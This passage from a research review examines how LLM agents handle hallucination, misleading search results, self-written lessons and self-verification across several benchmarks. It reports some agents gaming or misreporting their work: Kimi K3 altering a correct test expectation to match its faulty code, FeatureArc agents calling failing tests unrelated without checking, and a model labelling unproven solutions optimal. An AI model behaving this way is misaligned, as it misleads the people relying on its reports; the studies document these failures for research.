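The instruction to admit ignorance told the model to answer only if it recalled the fact, and otherwise to reply that it did not know and write a search query. Without search, this cut wrong answers from 263 to 45 and right answers from 15 to 6. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the instruction prevents the loss of 218*c* points but gives up nine. The total score rises if *c* is greater than 9/218, or about 0.04, so even a small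 penalty for wrong answers would justify the instruction.

The instruction removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers without any outside evidence, so self-generated signals can reduce hallucination if the model is allowed not to answer. They did not increase the number of correct answers. The model also remained poor at identifying which questions it could answer correctly, since 45 of the 51 answers it still gave were wrong.

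When the model could get results for its query, right answers rose from 6 to 180. Wrong answers also rose, from 45 to 54, because the model attempted many more questions. Attaching search results to every question produced 36 more right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than this setup did. An agent that decides when to search can fail to search when it is confidently wrong. The two setups also had different instructions, so the gap between their results is not an exact measure of this failure.

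These results come from a single run with one small model, and the search was unusually easy because it covered only the pages that SimpleQA's writers had cited as sources for these questions. Another comparison in the same study shows that searching a larger collection is harder. Qwen scored 59.7 on Hotpot Context, where the prompt supplies the paragraphs, and 26.8 on Hotpot FullWiki, where it had to search for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 66.2 to 30.4. The 72.0% on SimpleQA is best read as what a small model can do when the right page is easy to find.

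### Why rereading cannot replace a missing fact

One of Gou and colleagues' examples shows what a search result can do that a second look cannot. The question was who led the fire service in Hertfordshire, an English county. ChatGPT named Darryl Keen. It searched for its own answer and found that Keen had retired in July 2021, so it searched again and found that Alex Woodman had taken over that September. Nothing in the original answer was inconsistent or implausible, so no amount of rereading would have exposed the problem. (The dataset still listed Keen as the correct answer, so the correction lost points.)

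The difference can be put in terms of information. Let X be the missing fact, W the model's learned parameters and τ the record of the run. A review R is text that the model computes from W and τ, perhaps with some random sampling. It follows that

I(X; R | W, τ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In words, the review reveals nothing about the fact beyond what the parameters and the record already contained. A search result comes from a page that someone else wrote, so it has no such limit.

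Self-review can still help under this equation, because W may contain a fact that the first answer failed to use. A second pass can recover that fact, which may explain why ChatGPT gained 2.3 points on average from evidence it had written itself. This also fits the results on maths problems, where the question supplies everything the model needs. On GSM8K, ChatGPT's programs went from 72.5% correct to 77.0% after a critique without the output of a Python interpreter and to 78.2% after a critique with it, so the interpreter accounted for only 1.2 points of the 5.7-point gain.

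A model also has trouble rejecting an invented fact because the associations that made it seem likely in the first answer make it seem likely in the review. A check is informative only to the extent that right and wrong answers fare differently under it:

odds after approval = odds before × P(approval | right) / P(approval | wrong)

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. If its self-review approves 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has only a 55% chance of being right. If a search confirms 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, a confirmed answer has a 90% chance of being right. Search also helps when it finds no support for an answer, because the agent then has a reason to decline to answer.

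This reasoning assumes the pages are usually true. An agent that weighs search results nine times as heavily as doubt will also abandon a correct answer when the page is wrong.

### When the search results mislead

Most tests of search compare an agent that has good results with one that has none. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, added a third condition. They varied only whether tool calls returned true evidence, no evidence or misleading evidence, and kept the agent's prompt, actions, step limit and other settings fixed. In the main misleading condition, the software replaced the text the agent had requested with paragraphs from other pages. In a small additional test, a calculator returned results that were off by about 10%.

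| Model and task | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER (accuracy) | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K with calculator (accuracy) | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent did far worse with misleading evidence than with none. GPT-4o had the highest score without evidence because it could answer many of the HotpotQA questions from memory, but it lost almost all of that score when the evidence was misleading. A better search engine did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen one that could return exactly the right pages, its score with true evidence rose to 54.9, but its score with misleading evidence stayed at 4.8.

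Not all of these low scores represent invented facts. With misleading evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, so in many runs it probably kept searching until it ran out of steps. The 11.0% accuracy on FEVER is well below random guessing. The agent may often have given no verdict, or have decided that the evidence was insufficient, which is a reasonable response to irrelevant pages even though it counts as a failure. The calculator test is a clearer case of false information leading to false answers, because each wrong result was a specific number that looked normal, and the calculator returned the same one if the agent asked again.

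Randomly swapped paragraphs are also an extreme form of bad evidence. In a more realistic version, the search could return only decoy pages, which HotpotQA includes with each question because they cover similar topics but don't contain the answer. Qwen scored 9.5, still less than half its score with no evidence.

Agents recovered much better when the bad evidence stopped. If only the first search returned a decoy page and later searches worked normally, Qwen scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it reached with true evidence throughout. One wrong page does limited damage if the agent goes on to read a correct one. (An agent that saves a false conclusion as a lesson may carry it into later tasks.)

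### Warnings and filters

Agents trust search results too readily, and warning them helped only slightly in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The tests corrupted 30%, 50% and 70% of tool results and added a warning to the prompt that the results might be unreliable. Across Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the warning raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points, which is small compared with the drop caused by the corrupted results.

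Qwen runs with more hedging words in the first step were more likely to fail, so expressions of doubt were not a sign that the agent was resisting bad evidence. The agent could write that it was uncertain and still follow the misleading page, much as the models in Jiang and colleagues' tests acknowledged corrections without acting on them.

A filter outside the model detected corrupted search results almost perfectly but did not help much. For each query, it drew two results and compared their words. If the words overlapped enough, the agent saw the result. Otherwise, it saw a message that there were no results. In the tests with Qwen, the filter never let a corrupted result through, but it raised Qwen's F1 by at most 5.9 points. It lowered Llama's F1 at all three levels of corruption. The detection rate also overstates how well the filter would work in practice, because the simulated corruption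 rarely produced the same text twice. An outdated web page would return the same wrong text every time and pass the check.

To see why such an accurate filter helped so little, Zhang and colleagues divided the questions by whether Qwen could answer them from memory. With 70% of the results corrupted, the filter raised the success rate by 27.8 percentage points on the 72 questions that Qwen could usually answer unaided. On the other 220, the success rate fell by 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. After the filter removed a false page, the agent had to rely on its own memory, which didn't contain the needed fact for most questions.

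## Agents that write their own lessons after failing

Agents can save their conclusions after one run and read them before the next, so both useful discoveries and mistakes can carry over. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind.

### How Reflexion works

The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator decides whether it succeeded. If it failed, a language model reads the record of the attempt, the verdict and any earlier notes, then writes a short note with a diagnosis and advice. The harness saves the note, keeping only the last one to three, then resets the task and adds the saved notes to the prompt for the next attempt. This repeats until the evaluator passes an attempt or the attempts run out. The model gets no further training during this process.

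In one task from the household simulator ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp, both of which were on desk 1. The agent picked up the mug, went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there. The simulator returned "Nothing happens", and the attempt failed. The agent then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp. It succeeded because it had noted where the lamp was. The order it had blamed made no difference, since it took the mug first again.

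Reflexion combines an outside judgment of whether the agent succeeded with an explanation of what went wrong, which the agent's own model infers from the record of the attempt.

Shinn and colleagues' experiments differed in how they judged whether an attempt had succeeded. On HotpotQA, they compared the agent's answer with the reference answer, which an agent would not have in real use. ALFWorld reports only that a task is complete, so a fixed rule ended an attempt when the agent kept getting the same response to the same action or had taken more than 30 actions. In programming, the model wrote up to six tests itself, so the feedback was partly self-generated.

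With Reflexion, the agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflections. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The agent stopped working on a program once it passed the model's own tests, and such programs were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Reflexion did not clearly improve results in four attempts.

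Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the reflections separately, using GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust.

| Self-written tests | Written diagnosis | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 60% |
| no | yes | 52% |
| yes | no | 60% |
| yes | yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already correct, and it broke some correct programs. When it had tests but no diagnosis, it found errors but its changes did not fix them. Eight points is only four problems here, so the table is better evidence that tests and diagnosis work together than of how much they improve results.

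### Reflection compared with a fresh attempt

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared reflection with starting again in 12 recent models. The models had to write programs that solve optimization problems by a prescribed method. A program passed if it ran, if a judge model reading the code accepted its method, and if its result was within 1% of the best possible value. After a failure, the agent either started again from the original task or received its old program and a written diagnosis.

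Retries with reflection succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh attempts. Success with reflection depended heavily on what the agent had to diagnose. When the judge had named a defect in the method, the next attempt with reflection passed in 41 of 44 cases. When the agent was told only that the result missed the target, it passed in 25 of 64. Missed targets may also have been harder to fix, because most of the defects the judge named were claims that a solution was optimal when the program had not proved it, and an agent can fix that by changing a label.

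One model, Claude Sonnet 5, made nearly all of these claims. If they are counted as passes, reflection's lead after one retry shrinks from 27 to 8 of the 972 model-problem combinations. Cheng and colleagues also did not separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the old program.

Including a model's previous program in the prompt can hinder its next attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models often reproduced that program almost unchanged. Writing a reflection reduced this repetition but did not eliminate it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.1 points lower with reflection than with fresh attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model did equally well either way, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

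### A mug, a tomato and 14 attempts

Reflexion relies on the agent's own explanation of why it failed. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) checked these explanations in public logs of Reflexion agents that used GPT-3.5. The agents had up to 15 attempts at each of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and wrote at least one reflection on 50 of them.

Dixit and colleagues looked for stuck agents by calculating, for each task, the share of reflections after the first that nearly duplicated an earlier one. The share was at least half in 16 tasks. None of the 121 reflections that agents wrote on these tasks named the object the task was about.

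In one of these tasks, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The simulator stated this task at the start of every attempt, but the agent pursued a tomato for 14 attempts in a row, and all 14 of its reflections were about the tomato and a microwave.

A lesson that leaves out the object could still be sound advice, such as a note to stop repeating the same search. The notes about the tomato, however, were plainly false. It is harder to tell whether such notes cause failures, because a hard task could produce both repeated failures and repeated notes.

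Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks with the memory erased before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original runs with memory. It failed the other 14 within the limit of ten attempts, so false notes cannot fully explain those failures. In the original runs, the first attempts at the two solved tasks also had no reflections to read, yet they failed, so chance or some other difference between the runs must explain part of the contrast. The paper is also inconsistent about the original runs, because it lists between two and 14 attempts needed to solve each task but counts none of the 16 as solved.

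Dixit and colleagues suspect that agents make up explanations when told only that they failed. The researchers looked for stuck agents in three other sets of Reflexion logs.

| Tasks | Feedback after a failure | Tasks on which the agent was stuck |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | verdict only | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| WebShop | verdict only | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotpotQA | verdict only | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| HumanEval | unit test results | 4 of 23 (17%) |

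The HotpotQA figure does not belong in the same column because it counts all questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts, whether or not its reflections repeated. The other rows differ in much more than feedback, since writing a short function and shopping are very different tasks. In the coding task, the model also wrote the unit tests itself.

The WebShop reflections support the suspicion more directly. In just over half of those from stuck runs (121 of 218), the agent wrote that it had picked the wrong item without naming the requirement it had missed, such as size, colour or price, so it still did not know what to look for after reading the note.

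### Failures taken from the log

If a model explains its failures badly, the harness can take some of the facts from the log instead. Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that searched each failed run for actions that produced "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating. The harness listed these in the prompt with the simulator's responses. The model then had to explain each failure on the list and write a new plan.

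The number of reflections that named the right object rose from 0 of 121 to 134 of 156 (86%), and the share of near-duplicates fell from 64% to 10%. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than it had solved with no memory. The extra task was again to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent had spent its first three attempts following a search route for a different room. Once the prompt showed that its action had done nothing, it looked for another lamp and finished the task.

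The list of failures may not have caused the rise to 86%. The new prompt also restated the task and included an instruction to name the exact objects, and either change could have prevented the error with the tomato.

A change to the harness gave the agent the failed test and the type of error on the four HumanEval problems where its reflections had been repeating. The agent solved two of the four, the same number as before. It solved both at the first attempt, so it wrote no reflections on them. On the other two, it named the error in every reflection but repeated itself more than before.

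GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, kept track of the task without the parsed failures. All 142 of its reflections under the ordinary Reflexion prompt named the right object. It still solved only two of the 16 tasks, which suggests that something other than memory kept these agents from solving most of them. It also made a new kind of mistake in one task, where it copied the numbered plans from its reflections into its actions and the simulator could not carry them out.

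### Lessons in newer models

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnoses more strictly than by checking whether they name the right object. It uses 1,821 recorded runs in which annotators had marked the important failures. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B correctly judged whether a run contained a failure about 94% of the time, but they also found the right step and explained the failure correctly in fewer than 30% of runs.

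Huang, Cheng and colleagues then tested whether agents that had reflected on a failure would avoid a second, similar one. They placed each agent in a recorded run just before the second failure. For errors in a single step, agents avoided the second failure in 48.5% of cases where the model had diagnosed the first fully correctly, and in 37.3% of the rest. When the model had identified the right step but explained the error wrongly, the published figures imply that agents avoided the second failure only about 21% of the time. Failures that are easy to explain may also be easy to avoid, so reflection may not account for the whole difference.

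With Qwen3-32B, Reflexion scored 50.6 on ALFWorld, while an agent with no memory of earlier runs scored 50.7. The original gain of 22 points did not appear in this test, but the setups differ. The original agents retried the same task they had reflected on, while many agents in this test had to apply a lesson to a different task.

A lesson can also mislead when the agent did nothing wrong. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave 11 current models a choice between two tools with long records of use. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. Each model first wrote a lesson from a scripted run in which an agent chose the better tool and it happened to fail. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and both tools' records, and chose a tool for the next run.

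The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with that lesson in the prompt and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place, although they had the same records and the same information about the failure in both cases. With the lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time.

Some of these choices are defensible, because a recent failure could mean that a tool has just broken. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the record stated that failures were independent. Nakayashiki also tried using the same writing instructions for successes and failures, telling the model to say when nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%. The standard instructions for a failed run ask for a remedy, even though a run that failed through bad luck may not need one.

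Once an agent has stored a false lesson, it may never collect the evidence that would correct it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always fails with a certain setting, so it avoids the setting and never sees it work. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), some agents did worse after 30 hours of practice than at the start. One had written in its notes that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead.

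After failing, an agent can even advise itself to repeat the mistake. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries to do so, the system rejects the payment, and the agent blames the order of its steps. It then saves advice to reorder the steps and try the certificate again.

Two papers suggest ways to keep lessons open to correction. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) recommends storing the failed run with the lesson, so that the agent can recheck the evidence before relying on it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing a lesson on several kinds of case before saving it, because broad lessons often help with similar tasks but do harm where they don't apply. Under that rule, an agent would save the advice to throw blocks only if tests showed that throwing them worked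 better than placing them.

### Misjudging work after seeing the result

Reflexion needs a signal that an attempt failed. Without a grader, the agent has to judge this from what its tools return. Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, tested how well small models make this judgment when they translate questions into database queries. The agent wrote a query, saw the data or error message it produced, and could revise the query over up to six turns. At the end, it stated whether its answer was correct.

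Of the answers that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B marked as wrong, 54.3% were correct, so if it had reopened all of them for revision, most would not have needed it.

Zhu then trained the model in two ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. The second method also rewarded the agent for judging its answer correctly:

reward = r + αc

Here *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and *c* is 1 if the agent's judgement of that answer is accurate and 0 otherwise. Zhu set α to 0.1 for the first two thirds of training and to 0 for the rest.

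| Training | Answers that were right | Right, among those the agent called wrong | Wrong, among those the agent called right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 54.3% | 25.0% |
| Reward for correct answers | 75.1% | 44.4% | 22.8% |
| Added reward for accurate judgement | 76.5% | 7.7% | 22.4% |

Ordinary training changed the agent's judgement only slightly. Zhu attributes this to the use of a single reward for both the answer and the judgement. When the agent gives a wrong answer and admits that it is wrong, the low reward discourages the admission as well as the answer.

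The added reward almost stopped the agent from calling right answers wrong, but the agent also caught fewer of its errors, about 6% compared with about 15% after ordinary training. Zhu's scores imply that it called fewer than 2% of its answers wrong, when 23.5% were. A smaller model that wrote only one query per question did better with the added reward, catching around 30% of its errors with almost no false alarms. Zhu tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may judge their results better.

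A wrong query can fail silently by returning a tidy table that answers a different question. Failures may be even harder to notice in search results. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident, whereas running code gave them at least some errors to notice. The paper suggests that a search almost always returns something, and that agents trust their answers more because they have searched.

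## Coding agents told only that their work failed

Users can often tell that an agent's work is wrong when the agent can't. Someone who tries a new feature can see and report that it doesn't work without knowing why. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how much it helps current coding agents to be told only that their work failed, and whether the agents or other models could have reached that verdict themselves.

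### Twenty requests in a row

The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request reproduces a change the project's developers made. A language model wrote the specification from the tests the developers added with the change, and these tests are hidden from the agent. The agent receives one specification at a time, in a new conversation, along with the code left by the previous request. It edits the code, runs any checks it chooses and submits. A separate grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

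Ten models attempted every chain eight times. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all of its hidden tests. On average, the models completed 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate at 39.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest at 66.7%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2%. The same models complete about 95% of requests when given one at a time.

The gap between 95% and 51% can't show that mistakes spread. If each of 20 requests has a 0.95 probability of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even if no mistake ever affects later work. That is close to the 39% of attempts in which every request passed at its own step and nothing broke afterwards.

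### What an unnoticed mistake does to the next request

Cuadron and Gupta took requests that agents had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests, and let each agent go on to the next request. In these runs, each agent worked through the whole chain of requests in a single conversation. The researchers counted a request as failed only if it failed its own tests. Five models failed the next request 22% to 30% of the time after an unnoticed mistake, compared with 4% to 17% after a verified success.

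Difficult requests may come in clusters, which would also produce such a gap. Three of the models therefore attempted the same next requests starting from the developers' own code. The table shows how often they failed.

| Model | Starting from the developers' code | After an unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

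The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear. Unnoticed mistakes make later work worse, though by less than the first comparison suggested.

When agents build on existing code, whether that code has been verified matters far more than whether an agent or a developer wrote it. In another experiment, agents retried each request until their code passed the hidden tests, then attempted the next one. Across eleven models, they succeeded one percentage point less often on their own verified code than on the developers' code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. The comparison leaves out requests that an agent never managed to pass, so the finding applies only to the rest.

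In one chain, GPT-5.6 damaged its own earlier work. It had added three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function, to a library for command-line programs. Each decorator, used alone, registered the function as a command, as required. The next request was to let programmers stack all three on one function. GPT-5.6, now in a new conversation, searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It saw that the decorators had been added only in the latest commit and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered anything on their own. All 41 application tests it could see passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

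Across the benchmark, 44% of the first failures in a chain involved breaking something that had worked. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect of earlier mistakes. Ten agents worked without feedback on 73 tasks, each of which follows one feature through two to ten stages. To allow for difficulty, the researchers compared agents at the same stage of the same task. Agents passed the tests for the new behaviour 72.6% of the time if they had passed the previous stage and 29.0% if they had failed it. The effect is probably larger here because every stage extends the same feature, whereas a request in BOBA-Bench may have little to do with the one before it.

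Agents broke finished work much less often in FeatureArc. Of the runs whose new features worked at the end, 3.3% had broken older behaviour. This may be partly because the agents kept one conversation throughout, so they could still read what they had built and why.

### One message and one repair round

Cuadron and Gupta then had the harness notify the agent after each failed request that external verification had failed. The notice included an instruction to fix the code and resubmit, but no information about what was wrong. The agent had one repair round before the next request, working in a fresh conversation that also included the failed request's specification. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%.

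The gains differed widely between models. GLM-5.3 gained 22.1 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 7.1, but GPT-6 Astra gained only 2.9 and GPT-5.6 only 1.1. The gains of all three OpenAI models were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Astra and GPT-5.6 benefited much more in the other setting, where one conversation ran through the whole chain and they received the verdict in the same conversation where they had written the code. Astra's completion rate rose from 52.1% to 68.2%, and GPT-5.6's from 43.9% to 59.3%. The two settings define completion differently, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Still, it makes sense that an agent repairs code more easily when it can read its earlier reasoning than when it has to work out the code afresh.

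Starting a new conversation without telling the agent that its work had failed did not help. Cuadron and Gupta restored code that contained an unnoticed mistake, opened a new conversation and gave the agent the next request. Compared with continuing the old conversation, the failure rate on that request rose by 4.1 percentage points for Fable 5 and changed by about one point or less for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6.

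This control rules out the restart as the cause of the gain, but it does not isolate the effect of the verdict. The agents that received a verdict also got an extra round to work on the failed request, which the restarted agents did not. Cuadron and Gupta did not test an extra round with a neutral instruction to look again, so some of the eight-point gain may come from the extra round itself.

A successful repair seems to remove the harm to later work. In the continuous conversation, agents failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Agents probably repair easier mistakes more often, which would exaggerate this difference.

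The verdict was also unusually accurate. In the fresh-conversation runs, it came from the requests' hidden tests, which also helped determine whether the chain was complete. It left out failures of the project's original tests, and the agent got no repair round if the last request failed, but the agent was told about every other failure that counted. A user who tries a feature for a minute will miss far more failures, so their verdict should help less.

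### Naming the failing tests

Agents repaired far more mistakes when they were also told which tests had failed. The table shows the percentage of failures they repaired after one round with that information, compared with one or more rounds in which they were told only that their work had failed.

| Setting | Model | Bare verdict, one round | Bare verdict, repeated | Failing tests named, one round |
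|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous conversation | GPT-5.6 | 30.0 | 44.3 after three rounds | 46.4 |
| Continuous conversation | Kimi K3 | 29.5 | 48.2 after three rounds | 46.8 |
| Fresh conversation | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8 | 28.8 after four rounds | 44.5 |
| Fresh conversation | GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6 | 14.4 after four rounds | 37.1 |

In the continuous conversation, naming the tests once worked about as well as telling the agent three times only that its work had failed. In the fresh conversation, even four such rounds worked much less well than naming the tests once. The rates for these rounds are lower in the fresh conversation partly because an unfixed failure was counted again after every later request until the agent fixed it.

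The name of a failed test can be enough to help an agent diagnose the failure. One of the tests that GPT-5.6 broke in the decorator example was called "test_argument_decorator", which would have pointed it to the behaviour it had just removed. An agent that receives a second bare rejection learns only that its latest repair failed too. In the continuous conversation, GPT-5.6 had repaired 53.9% of its failures after eight rounds and Kimi K3 had repaired 58.7%, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points.

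More than half of the failures remained after one round of feedback naming the failed tests. The agent still has to work out the cause, a step where programmers' explanations helped GPT-4. It also has to work out the repair, which some validators' error messages include.

### New faults and false alarms

Repair rounds also broke working code. In the fresh-conversation setting, they increased the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. A round was more likely to break a passing test when the failing tests were named. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12.0% of rounds with named tests and 7.2% of rounds with the bare verdict, because it changed more code when it had the names. Repair rounds after bare verdicts also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. Without them, a typical chain took 182 to 739 calls, depending on the model.

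A person or a test can also reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this on 100 chains in the continuous conversation by randomly adding false rejections to the true ones. The table shows the percentage of chains completed.

| Verdicts | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 49 |
| All failures reported, no false alarms | 60 | 64 |
| One in ten correct submissions also rejected | 58 | 64 |
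| One in two correct submissions also rejected | 47 | 53 |

The agents almost never resubmitted correct work unchanged after being told it had failed. GPT-5.6 did so after 1.4% of these false alarms, and Astra after 0.7%. Fewer than 2% of false alarms led to a broken submission, so occasional ones did little harm. But when the harness rejected every other correct submission, the unnecessary repairs used about a third of all model calls, and most of the gain in completion disappeared.

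False alarms did more damage in fresh conversations. When the harness rejected one in ten correct submissions, between 3.5% and 11.4% of the false alarms led the agent to break a passing test, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76 of 100 chains when the verdicts were accurate, 69 when it received no verdicts, and 67 when the harness rejected half of its correct submissions.

This experiment also suggests that an extra round can help even when the verdict is a poor guide to correctness. With every second correct submission rejected, GPT-5.6 received 701 false rejections and only 57 true ones in the continuous conversation. It still repaired 25% of the true failures, compared with 33% when false alarms were rare. A harness that rejected everything might therefore get many of the same repairs, but it would put all of the correct work at risk. Much of the benefit of an accurate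 verdict is probably that the agent doesn't revise work that is already correct.

### Reviews by the author and by other models

A second model could in principle supply the verdict, so Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review finished code by all ten, including its own. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The reviewer did not know which model had written the code. It could read the specification and write and run tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

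The ten reviewers' verdicts were right 53% of the time on average. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half of the implementations were correct. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The GPT models rejected about half of the wrong implementations, but also 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It accepted about 92% of correct implementations and 77% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that the code is right by 0.92/0.77, or about 1.2. In the ordinary BOBA-Bench runs, about 91% of requests caused no new failure. Approval by Opus 5.5 would raise that to about 93%, which hardly justifies the review. GPT-6 Astra accepted correct and wrong code at nearly the same rate, so its approval would be almost useless as evidence that code is right. If used to supply verdicts, Astra would also raise more false alarms than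 the harness did in the worst case above and miss two fifths of the real failures.

Reviewers accepted wrong code more often when they had written it, even though they did not know it was theirs. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other authors'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. The simplest explanation is that a model reads the specification the same way when it reviews as when it writes, so it does not notice its own misreadings. Using a different model as the reviewer avoids some of this bias, but these results show that it is not enough.

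The errors were hard to find because most of the wrong implementations came from agents that had already run their own checks, so the obvious errors were gone. Some of the remaining failures could not be identified from the specification at all. A model re-examined the doubtful cases among 4,787 failed requests and concluded that in 795 of them a hidden test was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. A reviewer cannot deduce such a requirement by reading more carefully, but an agent told that its work failed the hidden tests at least knows that something is missing.

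### Why an agent's own tests miss its mistakes

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions. They failed the hidden tests 8.6% of the time overall and 8.3% of the time when their last local test run had passed. In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues found that 52.7% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test passed those hidden tests.

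The agent itself supplies the expected results in these tests, so if it misreads the specification, the same error can end up in both the code and the test.

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied 249 runs in which agents had submitted incorrect programs for finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures and materials respond to forces. In 28.5% of these runs, the agent's own tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with its code. Kimi K3, for instance, misinterpreted a material property and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

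Inadequate test coverage was even more common, occurring in 73.1% of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape. The study included only failed submissions, so these percentages describe why agents submitted faulty programs and can't be used to estimate how often self-written tests mislead an agent overall.

Agents can also dismiss a test that catches a real error. In another finite element task, Kimi K3 calculated a correct expected value, then replaced it with one that matched its faulty program. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended on a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. In only 23 cases had it run the test on the original code to confirm this.

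More thorough checks helped only somewhat. When an agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in FeatureArc, 54.9% of the stages were correct, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which incorrect code had passed checks that looked complete. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet, so the agent had misread or overlooked information it already had.

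### Checking during the work

Self-written checks look much more useful earlier in a run. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. In each run, they located the first complete solution, recreated it in a clean environment and graded it, so they could compare the agent's later checks with that grade.

The agents nearly always checked their work, and their checks exposed 61.4% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when the checks found nothing, it was right only 51.5% of the time. The agents repaired about half of the errors they found, and their work after the first complete solution raised their average success rate by 25.4 percentage points.

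One agent had written a script that waits for a database to start. When it tested the script with an address that included a port number, the database program returned an error that no database called "db:5432" existed. The agent saw that the script had split the address in the wrong place, and it replaced that code. The error let the agent find the mistake without knowing the correct answer in advance.

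These results may be stronger than those from FeatureArc and BOBA-Bench because the studies graded the work at different stages. Luo and colleagues graded the first complete solution, when many errors were still easy to expose. The other two studies graded the agent's final submission, after it had fixed the errors its tests could find. An agent's own tests can therefore improve its work considerably and still be a poor indicator of whether the final version is correct.

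### A tester that cannot see the code

Hamdi and colleagues also tried having a second agent do the testing. The tester saw the task and could run the compiled program, but it could not read the source code or the coder's conversation. It wrote its own tests, kept them from one version to the next and sent the coder written feedback with the names of the failing tests. Only the tester could approve the final submission.

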